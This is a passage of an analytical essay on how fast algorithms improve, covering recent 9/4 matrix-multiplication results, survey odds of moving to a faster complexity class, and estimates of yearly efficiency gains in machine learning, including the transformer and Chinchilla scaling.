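Other researchers have since proved the 9/4 bound in their own ways. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, extend it from the complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit algorithm. Its basic step obtains c + 2 products of polynomials from only c multiplications, though the polynomials become slightly longer. Repeating the step brings the exponent as close as one likes to

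(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/c).

This is 2.367 for c = 10 and 2.261 for c = 100, and it approaches 2.25 as c grows. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) shows that the ingredients of its version of the proof cannot give anything better, which is again a limit on a technique.

The lowest possible exponent for matrix multiplication may already be known. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI released a preprint on 24 November claiming that no exact algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4. OpenAI argues that a faster method would let someone compress the networks that check lists for repeated items further than is possible. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the best exponent is 2, so at least one of the claims is wrong.

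OpenAI has published a computer-checked version of its proof. But *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that this version covers only calculations without division, and that as of 25 November nobody had announced an independent review. Until experts have checked the proof, it is safer to treat the lower bound as 2.

None of this makes real programs faster. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous. *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* (2024) found that even an exponent below 2.5 requires matrices larger than the number of atoms in the visible universe when using the older technique. Constant factors have mattered far more in practice. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* reports that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices with three plain loops in Python took over two minutes. A standard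 library took 40 milliseconds, more than 3,000 times faster, mainly because it runs compiled code and uses the processor's fast memory well.

### The odds of moving to a faster class

Pairs of families can show that the same initial cost can lead to different final costs, but we need the whole survey to see how often this happens. The first algorithm took exponential time in 31% of Sherry and Thompson's families, polynomial time that was quadratic or slower in 50%, and n log n time or less in 19%. They calculated the yearly chance of moving from one class to another by dividing the number of families that moved each year by the number that could have, then averaging over 1940 to 2019. The chance was 1.55% for moving from cubic to quadratic and 0.5% for moving from quadratic to linear.

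If the yearly chance p of an improvement stays constant, the chance of that improvement within 50 years is 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰. This gives 54% for cubic to quadratic time and 22% for quadratic to linear. A cubic problem would have about a 7% chance of both improvements within 50 years. The maximum subarray problem went from cubic to linear time in at most five years.

These odds depend on several assumptions:

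- **The rate does not change.** In fact about a third of existing families improved in the 1970s and only 7% in the 2010s, by Liu's count, so the odds for a problem that is cubic today are probably lower.
- **All families in a class have the same chance.** Some can't improve at all. If half of the cubic families were already optimal and the other half moved at 3.1% a year, the yearly average would start at 1.55%, but only 40% would have moved after 50 years.
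- **Every year counts equally.** A year with three cubic families has as much weight as a year with thirty, so a single early discovery can noticeably raise the average.

The classes are also coarse. Sherry and Thompson round up, so an n^2.7 algorithm counts as cubic, and an improvement from n^2.9 to n^2.8 doesn't change an algorithm's class. The 22% excludes quadratic algorithms that improved only to n log n. In their earlier version with 128 families, the chance of going from quadratic to linear was 0.41% per year, or 19% over 50 years.

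About 35 of the 113 families started out exponential. Liu's data seem to include 26 whose best algorithm is still exponential or nearly so, which suggests that about nine became polynomial. The number may be higher, because roughly 15 families improved by more than 1000% a year, nearly all of them by going from exponential to polynomial. So roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the families that started out exponential became polynomial, and most seem to have stayed slow. This is only an estimate, because the two studies define some families differently.

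There doesn't seem to be a study that tries to predict the running time of the best algorithm from that of the first across many problems. Such a study would also be easy to misread, because the best algorithm can't be slower than the first. Problems that start out linear must end up linear or better, while only those that start out exponential can end up exponential, and this alone would produce a correlation. A more useful study would include only problems that had room to improve, and the pairs suggest that the first running time predicts very little among those.

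### Isn't the first algorithm arbitrary?

A more basic objection to all of these comparisons is that anyone can make a problem's "initial cost" as high as they like by adding pointless steps to an algorithm.

One response is to start from the first algorithm that somebody seriously proposed. This excludes deliberately absurd algorithms, but historians can disagree about what counts, as they do for matrix chain multiplication, the problem of finding the order of multiplying a chain of matrices that takes the fewest scalar multiplications. In Liu's example, with matrices of 6 × 5, 5 × 8 and 8 × 4, multiplying the first two first takes 432 scalar multiplications, and multiplying the last two first takes 280. Liu counts trying every order as the first algorithm, while Lynch starts with the cubic-time one.

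Another response is to define brute force strictly, as listing every possible answer and checking each one, so that the problem statement determines the number of steps. But the same problem can have more than one natural list. A round trip through 20 stops can be listed as one of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders of the stops, or as one of about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷ sets of roads from the 190 that connect them.

The strict definition also makes the initial algorithm's running time almost useless for predicting a faster one's. Brute force has to go through 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders both to sort 20 names and to solve the traveling salesman problem with 20 stops. Mergesort sorts the names in at most 69 comparisons, while Held and Karp's method takes about 400 million steps to solve the traveling salesman problem, and no known method solves it in time polynomial in the number of stops.

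A slow first attempt may also reflect the programmer's choices more than the difficulty of the problem. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a widely used software library that counted how often each English word appeared in the translation of a sentence containing a given French word. It checked all 900 million possible word pairs against each of 100,000 sentences, which took about 90 trillion operations. Counting only the pairs that occurred in the sentences took about 10 million operations. This nine-million-fold reduction required little more than reordering three loops and storing the counts more compactly.

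The objection is right about ratios. The gap between the first method and the best one depends on an arbitrary choice of first method, and an enormous gap may just mean that the first method was bad. The upper bound still holds, because even a bad algorithm shows that the problem needs no more computation than that algorithm uses. But a high upper bound is evidence that the problem needs a lot of computation only if competent people have tried to lower it.

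### Better clues than the starting cost

A matching lower bound settles the question within the rules it assumes. Conditional bounds are nearly as useful if one accepts their assumptions. But a bound for exact answers is little help in predicting how long approximate ones take. The traveling salesman problem and set cover (choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item) are both NP-hard. When the stops are points on a map, Li and colleagues report algorithms that find a nearly shortest trip in time proportional to the number of stops, though with large constants. For set cover, probably no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer much better than ln n times the optimum, where n is the number of items and ln n is about 14 for a million items.

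Structure that an algorithm can exploit is the next best clue. A commenter on *True Stories* passes on a rule from the programmer Chris Rackauckas that the more information about a problem an algorithm uses, the more efficient it is. Examples of such structure include the runs in a search tree and the zeros in a matrix that consists mostly of them, where skipping the zeros can reduce the time needed to invert the matrix from n³ to roughly n. Structure is often hard to see. Some matrices have few zeros but are the sum of a matrix of mostly zeros and a simple correction, and a programmer has to know how to separate the two. Finding structure is therefore good evidence that a faster method exists, but failing to find it is much weaker evidence that none does.

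If many capable people have worked on a problem for decades, the best known running time is probably closer to the best possible one than a first attempt's would be. But matrix multiplication had received that much attention, and the exponent in its best known running time fell by less than 0.005 in 36 years and then by 0.12 in about two months.

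## How fast is machine learning becoming more efficient?

Estimates of progress in machine learning come from comparing trained models. Most imply that the training compute needed for a fixed result falls by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 each year. Each estimate is very uncertain, and some that look alike measure different things.

### Two estimates for image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown reran 15 publicly available image classifiers with few adjustments and found that the training compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) restates this as a 97.7% reduction. Hernandez and Brown report that the compute needed halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by a factor of 1.7 a year. They wrote that gains of only 2x every five years would be a clear sign of a slowdown.

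In the same study, efficiency improved much faster for translation. A 2017 transformer matched a 2014 model on an English-to-French test with 61 times less compute, which means the compute needed halved about every six months. Each of these rates depends on one reference model and one test.

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu extended an existing dataset of image classifiers and fitted one formula to all of them, so that their estimated rate wouldn't depend on a single reference level. They found a halving time of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. This is equivalent to a factor of 2.5 a year, with an interval from 1.4 to 10.

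They give two reasons why their rate is faster than Hernandez and Brown's. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target by later standards, and easy targets make progress look slow. Their own figures show how much the target matters:

| Share of images labelled correctly at the first guess | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
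| 88% | 0.7 months |

The last row would mean a 250,000-fold improvement every year. The figure is so large because early methods might never reach 88% with any realistic amount of compute, so the "savings" over them have almost no limit. But the easy target can't be the main reason for the gap. The top row's target of 60% is slightly below AlexNet's score of about 63% by this measure, and its halving time is still less than half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months.

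Their other reason is that Hernandez and Brown reran old models with modern software libraries, which hid some of the progress. This seems weak too, since a faster library doesn't change how many operations a model needs. Library speed matters only where Erdil and Besiroglu estimated compute from how long a chip ran, usually assuming that it ran at 30% of its top speed. The disagreement probably comes more from the choice of models and the fitted formula.

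### Adding the date to a scaling law

The formula is an extended scaling law. A scaling law describes how a model's error falls as the model and its training data grow. A widely used version, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

A language model's loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited N and D. Researchers find A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to real models.

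This law describes one training method. To allow for better methods, the "augmented" version gives a model from a later year credit for more parameters and data than it really has:

effective N = N × e^(g_N × t) and effective D = D × e^(g_D × t),

where t is the number of years since some starting date. If newer models have a lower loss than their size and data would predict, the fit produces positive growth rates. Training compute is about 6 × N × D operations, so effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D, and the halving time is ln 2 divided by that sum.

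The version for images uses compute and data instead of parameters and data, and predicts accuracy instead of loss. In the fitted formula, each calendar year adds 0.159 to the model's compute score, and each unit of ln(compute) adds 0.154. A year of better methods therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. At that rate, the compute needed halves about every 8.1 months. Erdil and Besiroglu then refitted the formula to many random resamples of their data, and the average halving time was slightly longer, at 8.95 months.

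The law assumes a constant rate of progress. Erdil and Besiroglu made this assumption because they had too little data to fit a separate rate for each year, and they warn against reading it as evidence that progress was steady.

### Language models up to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to text in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and tested another 25 themselves. About 231 models, from 2012 to 2023, had enough information to use. The tests used three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. After comparing about 90 versions of the formula, they chose one that gives a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3).

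Taken literally, the fitted numbers imply that better methods halve the number of parameters needed about every 12 years and the amount of data needed about every nine months. Together, these rates give a halving time of 8.7 months, close to the reported median. But neither rate on its own is statistically distinguishable from zero. When the data are resampled, one rate tends to rise as the other falls, so the fit constrains their combined effect much better than the split between them.

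The result is fairly stable across formulas. The ten that predicted best have a median halving time of 7.8 months, although the interval widens to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. As a simpler check that needs no scaling law, Ho and colleagues (2024) looked for later models that matched three well-known older ones and compared the training compute directly. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, compared with 6.9 months for Gopher and 14.9 for Megatron-LM. They don't rely on these figures, because few later models match an old one closely enough and also have a known training compute.

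The study uses the term "algorithmic progress" loosely. Cleaner training text lowers the loss just as a better design does, and the method cannot distinguish them. Later models can also use more of the preceding text when they predict a token. By a rough calculation in the paper, the yearly drop in loss from this alone could be 10% to 60% as large as the drop from all algorithmic progress. But the study leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to reason step by step.

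### Where the 22,000-fold figure comes from

Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient in total between 2014 and 2023. People often quote this figure for 2012 to 2023, but it starts in 2014 because the earliest model in the data with known training compute dates from that year.

The arithmetic is also looser than five digits suggest:

| Period | Halving time | Total gain |
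|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 8.4 months | 7,400 |
| 10 years | 8.4 months | 20,000 |
| 11 years | 8.4 months | 54,000 |
| 11 years | 8 months | 93,000 |

The published total fits best if "2014 to 2023" means ten full calendar years. If the total covered the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, the halving time would be 9.2 months, still well inside the interval. Using the rounded halving time of 8 months over those eleven years gives a total four times the published one.

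Uncertainty about the rate affects the total efficiency gain far more than the dates do. The 95% interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, a halving time of 4.5 months gives a 17-million-fold gain, while 14.3 months gives about 190-fold.

The total is also an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues (2024) call it naive and say they saw no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. Nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute for such a comparison. Ho and colleagues add that some innovations help only in large models and others stop helping as models grow, so multiplying yearly gains over a decade may give a figure that doesn't apply to any model somebody could build.

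Physical compute grew even more, doubling about every six months, or roughly a million-fold since 2014. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute. The paper also estimates how much each ingredient of a newer model contributes by swapping the ingredients in, in every possible order, and averaging the effects. By this method, larger models and datasets account for 60% to 95% of the improvement, and algorithms for the remaining 5% to 40%. For image classifiers, the algorithmic share was 25% to 70%.

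### Better methods or bigger computers?

The newest models tend to have both the most compute and the best training methods, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Ho and colleagues (2024) list this correlation among the limitations of their study.

A small error in the estimated effect of compute causes a large error in the estimated effect of better methods. At a halving time of 8.4 months, methods improve by a factor of 2.7 a year. Compute grew by a factor of 4 a year, so the total yearly improvement in models was equivalent to using 10.8 times more compute. If compute's true exponent in the scaling law is 20% larger than the fitted one, 7.2 times more compute would explain the same improvement. Compute growth still accounts for a factor of 4, which leaves a factor of only 1.8 for methods. If the true exponent is 20% smaller, methods account for a factor of 4.9.

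Over nine years, a 1.8-fold improvement each year compounds to about 210-fold, while the original rate compounds to 7,400-fold. So a 20% error in one exponent can change the total improvement by a factor of 35.

An error of that size is entirely possible, because the estimated exponent for data is 0.040, with a 95% interval from 0.023 to 0.062. About 80% of the models with known compute also lie in a range where two rival scaling laws make similar predictions, so it is hard to tell from them which law is right.

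The interval for the halving time already allows for random error of this kind, but not for bias. Mistakes in the recorded size of models or datasets usually make scale look less effective than it is. The fit then attributes too much of the improvement to the date, which exaggerates algorithmic progress. The opposite bias is possible if the labs with the most compute also have the best methods in any given year, because the fit then attributes some of the effect of their methods to compute.

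The best remedy would be to compare models that differ in compute and nothing else.

### Capability across 38 benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that, and its data includes the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024 on. Most benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are useful for only a year or two because models soon get nearly everything right. The paper therefore combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Each model gets a capability number and each benchmark gets a difficulty number. A model's expected score is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and it rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty.

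To find a rate of algorithmic progress, the paper assumes that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k says how much compute helps and b reflects the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

k comes from models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe, so differences within such a family can't come from better methods. Three generations of Meta's Llama models had enough data to estimate k, and their average is 0.168. Among models that led in capability when they came out, b rose by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

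The price of this cleaner design is very little data, since each family has only four models:

| Family used to find k | k | Yearly factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 | 2–10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 1–10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 | 7–50 |

The published range of 1 to 50 runs from the lowest of these limits to the highest. Ho and colleagues (2025) are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 estimate but found no strong reason to leave it out. Without it, the yearly factor is 4 or 5.

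A rough calculation shows why k has so much influence. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 a year. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, which is 1.5 in natural logarithms, the logarithm of the yearly gain from methods is 0.55/k − 1.5. With a k of 0.20 the gain is about 3.5-fold, and with 0.12 it is about 22-fold, close to the figures in the table. The estimate in the language model study was sensitive to k in the same way, but here the value of k comes from an independent, though noisy, measurement.

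The paper also gives a second rate, a factor of 9 a year, with a range from 3 to 40. This rate tracks the models with the highest b, meaning those that did best for their compute, while the rate of 6 tracks the most capable models at each date. A developer can produce a very efficient small model without setting a record for capability.

A factor of 6 is more than twice the earlier rate for language models, although the wide intervals overlap. Part of the gap may come from what the tests measure. A model that has learned to reason step by step can do much better on mathematics questions without being better at predicting Wikipedia articles. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, an index of its research, summarizes a 2025 analysis that found reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. The earlier study would not capture this improvement, because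 its data ends in 2023 and it counts only the main training run.

Epoch AI still updates the capability scale, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with a score of 166. Calculating an efficiency rate from the scale also requires each model's training compute. In the title of its February 2026 guide to algorithmic progress, Epoch AI calls it "The least understood driver of AI progress".

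### The price of a fixed score

Training a model is a one-time cost, while running it costs money with every question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures how quickly running costs fall. It multiplies prices from archived web pages, covering April 2024 to November 2025, by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. It includes token counts because a reasoning model may cost less per token but produce many more tokens.

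They then estimated how much the price of reaching a fixed score fell each year. Their main results cover only models on the price-performance frontier, meaning those that no earlier model beat on both price and score.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3x | 2.4–11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7x | 5.3–25.9 |
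| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 4.7x | 0.7–32 |

The interval for software is so wide that it includes no progress at all.

Prices also fall because companies compete and chips get cheaper. To remove the effect of competition, the study looks at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so providers can't charge much more than the computing costs them. Prices for these models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on the science questions and 4.7 on the mathematics. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the study estimates that algorithmic progress lowered prices by a factor of about 3.2 a year on science (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) and 3.3 on mathematics.

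The hardware adjustment may be slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, so they divide by 1.43. But according to the title of the source they cite, performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. Dividing by 1.3 instead would make the estimate for science 3.5.

The choice of models makes a much bigger difference. When the regression includes every open-weight model, not just those on the frontier, the price of a fixed science score falls by a factor of only 1.2 a year. After the hardware adjustment the factor is 0.85, which means efficiency got slightly worse, though the interval runs from 0.4 to 1.7. The study suggests that many developers had other goals, such as speed. So the factor of 3 describes the models with the lowest price for a given score at each date, and typical models may have improved much more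 slowly.

As with image classifiers, the rate of improvement depends on the level of performance. The price of reaching the highest range of science scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. The first model to reach a new level is often large and expensive, which leaves later models a lot of room to reduce the cost. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This cost can rise while the price of a given score falls because developers spend more than they save in order to reach higher scores. The fall in prices is useful for forecasting when today's best performance will be cheap, and the rise in running costs for forecasting what the next record will cost.

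### Several meanings of "3x a year"

Halving training compute every eight months is about the same rate of improvement as cutting running costs to a third every year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post by a self-described non-expert, argues that this similarity is a coincidence.

A common rule of thumb supports this. Running costs are proportional to a model's number of parameters, which grows with the square root of training compute if developers choose the model's size to get the most out of their training budget. A threefold fall in running costs would correspond to a ninefold fall in training compute, while a threefold fall in training compute would reduce running costs by a factor of only 1.7.

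In practice, developers often break that rule through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. The small model is cheap to run, and it may seem to need little training compute if one ignores the compute that went into the large one. The blog post proposes distillation as the main reason for the fall in running costs, which is plausible, though the post doesn't test it. Ho and colleagues (2025) excluded distilled models from their estimate for this reason, while *The Price of Progress* counts distillation as algorithmic progress. Both choices make sense, because distillation lowers the cost of using an existing capability but can't produce the first model with that capability.

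The post also discusses a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithmic progress was worth perhaps 4x a year. Over seven years that would be 16,000-fold, which the post calls unbelievable. Amodei may have meant only the current rate, though, and he gave 1.68x for 2020. Double counting may partly explain the high figure. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys so many more that communication between them lowers this to 40%. If its engineers get it back to 60%, training becomes 1.5 times faster, and the company may call this algorithmic progress. But each chip is only doing as much useful work as before the purchase, so multiplying the 1.5 by the growth in the number of chips counts the same gain twice.

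How much the definition matters is clearest in a single example. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source model, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. That is about 600 times cheaper after seven years, or a factor of 2.5 a year. The post guesses at how the total might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
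| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better training data | 8 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Fitting the software to the hardware | 2.5 |

These numbers are only an illustration, because the author chose them to multiply to 600. Without the hardware improvements, the total is a factor of 100, or 1.9 a year. The learning algorithms alone contribute a factor of 5, or 1.26 a year. Better data could easily be the largest factor, because nanochat learned from carefully selected educational pages and GPT-2 from pages Reddit users had linked to. The advantage would probably be smaller on a test of predicting ordinary web text.

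### The estimates side by side

The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is 2.5x a year, with a range from 1.5x to 7.5x. It pools older estimates, which are the price study's figure for science questions, the two scaling-law estimates, and a much lower figure of about 1.09x a year from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. That last figure includes only gains that don't depend on the scale of the model.

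Tadepalli wanted to know how quickly AI gets cheaper to run. He says the training estimates don't really measure this, but he includes them because the price study covers few models and a short period. His result summarizes the disagreement reasonably well, but it adds no new measurements, and three of his four sources contain no models from after 2023.

The table converts all the rates to yearly factors.

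| Study | What gets cheaper | What is held fixed | Period | Yearly factor | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 15 models, one accuracy level |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute | Accuracy on ImageNet | 2012–2022 | 2.5 | 1.4–10 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Training compute | Loss on Wikipedia and Penn Treebank text | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
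| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | Training compute | Capability across 38 benchmarks | up to 2025 | 6 | 1–50 (range over three model families) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most efficient models | Training compute | Capability across 38 benchmarks | up to 2025 | 9 | 3–40 (range over three model families) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running cost, adjusted for hardware | Score on science questions | 2024–2025 | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 (90%) |
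| Gundlach and colleagues | Running cost, adjusted for hardware | Score on mathematics problems | 2024–2025 | 3.3 | 1.4–7.9 (90%) |
| GPT-2 and nanochat | Training cost, including hardware | Score on reasoning and knowledge tests | 2019–2026 | 2.5 | One pair of models |
| Tadepalli | Mixture of training and running | Differs by source | 2012–2025 | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 (pooled) |

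## Do machine learning gains grow with scale?

Yearly rates for machine learning are usually calculated as if a better training method saved the same share of compute at every model size. Asymptotic improvements in classical algorithms save a larger share as n grows. The gains from at least one innovation in language models, the switch to the transformer in 2017, also seem to grow with scale, while most others look more like constant-factor improvements. But the evidence comes from very small models, and the most striking figures are extrapolations.

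### Two power laws with different slopes

As training compute C grows, a language model's loss falls toward a floor that no amount of compute can lower. Suppose the distance above that floor is p × C^(−a) for an old training method and q × C^(−b) for a new one, where b is larger than a. To match an old model trained with compute C, the new method needs an amount C′ for which

q × C′^(−b) = p × C^(−a).

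Solving for C′ gives C′ = (q/p)^(1/b) × C^(a/b), and dividing C by this gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C/C′ = (p/q)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b).

If a and b are equal, C cancels out and the gain is constant. If b is larger, the gain grows with C as long as both power laws hold.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM, the standard type of language model before 2017, and 0.093 for a modern transformer. Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the gain by 10^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or 1.9. With their fitted constants (p = 39.7 and q = 86.2), the gain is about 7 for an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, 14 at 10¹⁷ and 26 at 10¹⁸.

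That is slow growth by classical standards, since going from quadratic to linear time multiplies the gain by 10 whenever n grows tenfold. But C doesn't correspond exactly to n, because n is part of the task and C is the compute the developer uses. The difficulty of the target is a closer match to n. To get within a distance d of the floor, the old method needs (p/d)^(1/a) operations. If we let n be 1/d, the LSTM is roughly an O(n¹⁵) method and the transformer an O(n¹¹) method. Halving the distance to the floor takes about 31,000 times as much compute with the LSTM and 1,700 times as much with the transformer. On this view the transformer is a big asymptotic improvement, though both methods need enormous amounts of compute on hard targets.

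### Small gains that don't multiply

Gundlach and colleagues started with ablations, experiments that revert one part of a model at a time to see how much it contributes. They measured how much compute each version of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all versions reached.

| Change | What it affects | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The function each unit applies to its input | 1.17 |
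| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | How the model keeps track of word order | 1.44 |
| RMSNorm before each step instead of after | How the model keeps its internal numbers in a workable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | The rule for adjusting parameters during training | 1.67 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | How the size of those adjustments changes over time | under 1.05 |

These gains are smaller in combination. If we multiply the separate estimates, including the one for replacing the LSTM, a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM at this loss, but it was measured at 7.9 times. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the parts that changed after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues tested these parts together by comparing the modern transformer with a "retro" one that had the old activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate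 schedule. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern version was 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one.

They compare this to a Model T engine, which would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. Reverting one part breaks its fit with the others, so the ablation overstates that part's contribution. The size of the effect is uncertain, because 7.9 and 1.33 come from curves fitted to many runs, while comparing individual runs gives 5.9 and 2.7. But both pairs are below the products, so combining published gains one paper at a time will tend to overstate the total.

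The ablations also leave out some improvements that are hard to test in a small model. Published estimates of these gains are about 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, about 3x for better datasets and about 1.6x for better tokenizers, which split text into tokens. Including these brings the total gain to only about 76x, compared with the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models in 2024. That leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

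### The transformer and the Chinchilla correction

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether scale could explain the difference by training transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. The gap in compute between the two widened as the models improved. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. Getting from the first loss to the second takes about 27 times as much compute with a transformer and nearly 100 times as much with an LSTM.

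An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier tokens. A transformer uses attention, which compares each token directly with the tokens before it, and can process all the tokens of a training text at once. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so the transformer has worse asymptotic complexity than the LSTM. A survey like Sherry and Thompson's could therefore have counted the transformer, the most important advance in language models, as a step backward.

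The modern and retro transformers had exponents of 0.093 and 0.089, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as practically the same. I would be a little more careful, because by the formula above a difference of 0.004 would roughly double the gain as compute grows from 10¹⁵ to 10²² FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also found no clear difference in slope between AdamW and SGD.

Another gain that grows with scale came from correcting a mistake about how to divide a fixed training budget between parameters and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any budget increase to add parameters. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow about equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Later work traced the 2020 error to the use of small models, a parameter count that left out the table of token representations, and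 a warm-up period at the start of training that was the same length for every model.

With 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens. The fitted formula that Gundlach and colleagues use for Chinchilla scaling gives about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. From this formula they derive the gain from switching to the better rule, which works out as follows:

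| Training compute under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Gain from switching |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules happen to agree, so nobody would have noticed the mistake at that scale. These gains are calculated by assuming that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022 and the Chinchilla rule afterward. For many models, nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

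### Accounting for a factor of 3,360

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023. The factors multiply, so the researchers compared contributions by their logarithms, which add.

| Source | Factor | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, under Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
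| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two gains that depend on scale make up 88% of the total. The total is still a factor of 6.5 short of 22,000. Better data and tokenizers, which are not included in the total, could explain most of that gap, since the published estimates of their gains multiply to about 5.

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same calculation gives only about a 20-fold gain over the whole period. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this is less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies over ten years. A university group that trained small models throughout would therefore have gained more from new chips than from new algorithms. The standard assumption is still that better algorithms benefit everyone equally. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) ask whether models trained on a small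 fixed budget can catch up with the largest ones. They assume the same yearly gain from algorithms for both, even though four of them also worked on the scaling experiments. If most gains need scale, the models on a small budget would fall further behind than their calculation implies.

The total also depends on the direction of the comparison. According to the fitted curves, a retro transformer could match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP using about 230 times less compute. But an LSTM would need about 1,400 times more compute to match a retro transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The published factors for the first two rows multiply to about 1,300, so they seem to use the second comparison, even though the paper's formal definition of the gain uses the first. Using the first comparison throughout would reduce the total from 3,360 to roughly 600. Both are valid, but a forecaster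 who wants to know how much compute an existing training run could have saved needs the smaller figure.

### Exponential against one baseline, flat against another

A gain that grows with scale can look like continuing progress even when nobody is discovering anything. On an input of length n, Kadane's algorithm for the maximum subarray problem is faster than brute force by a factor of n². If a user's inputs double in length every year, the speed-up over brute force quadruples every year, although the algorithm never changes. Someone already using the algorithm would see no improvement.

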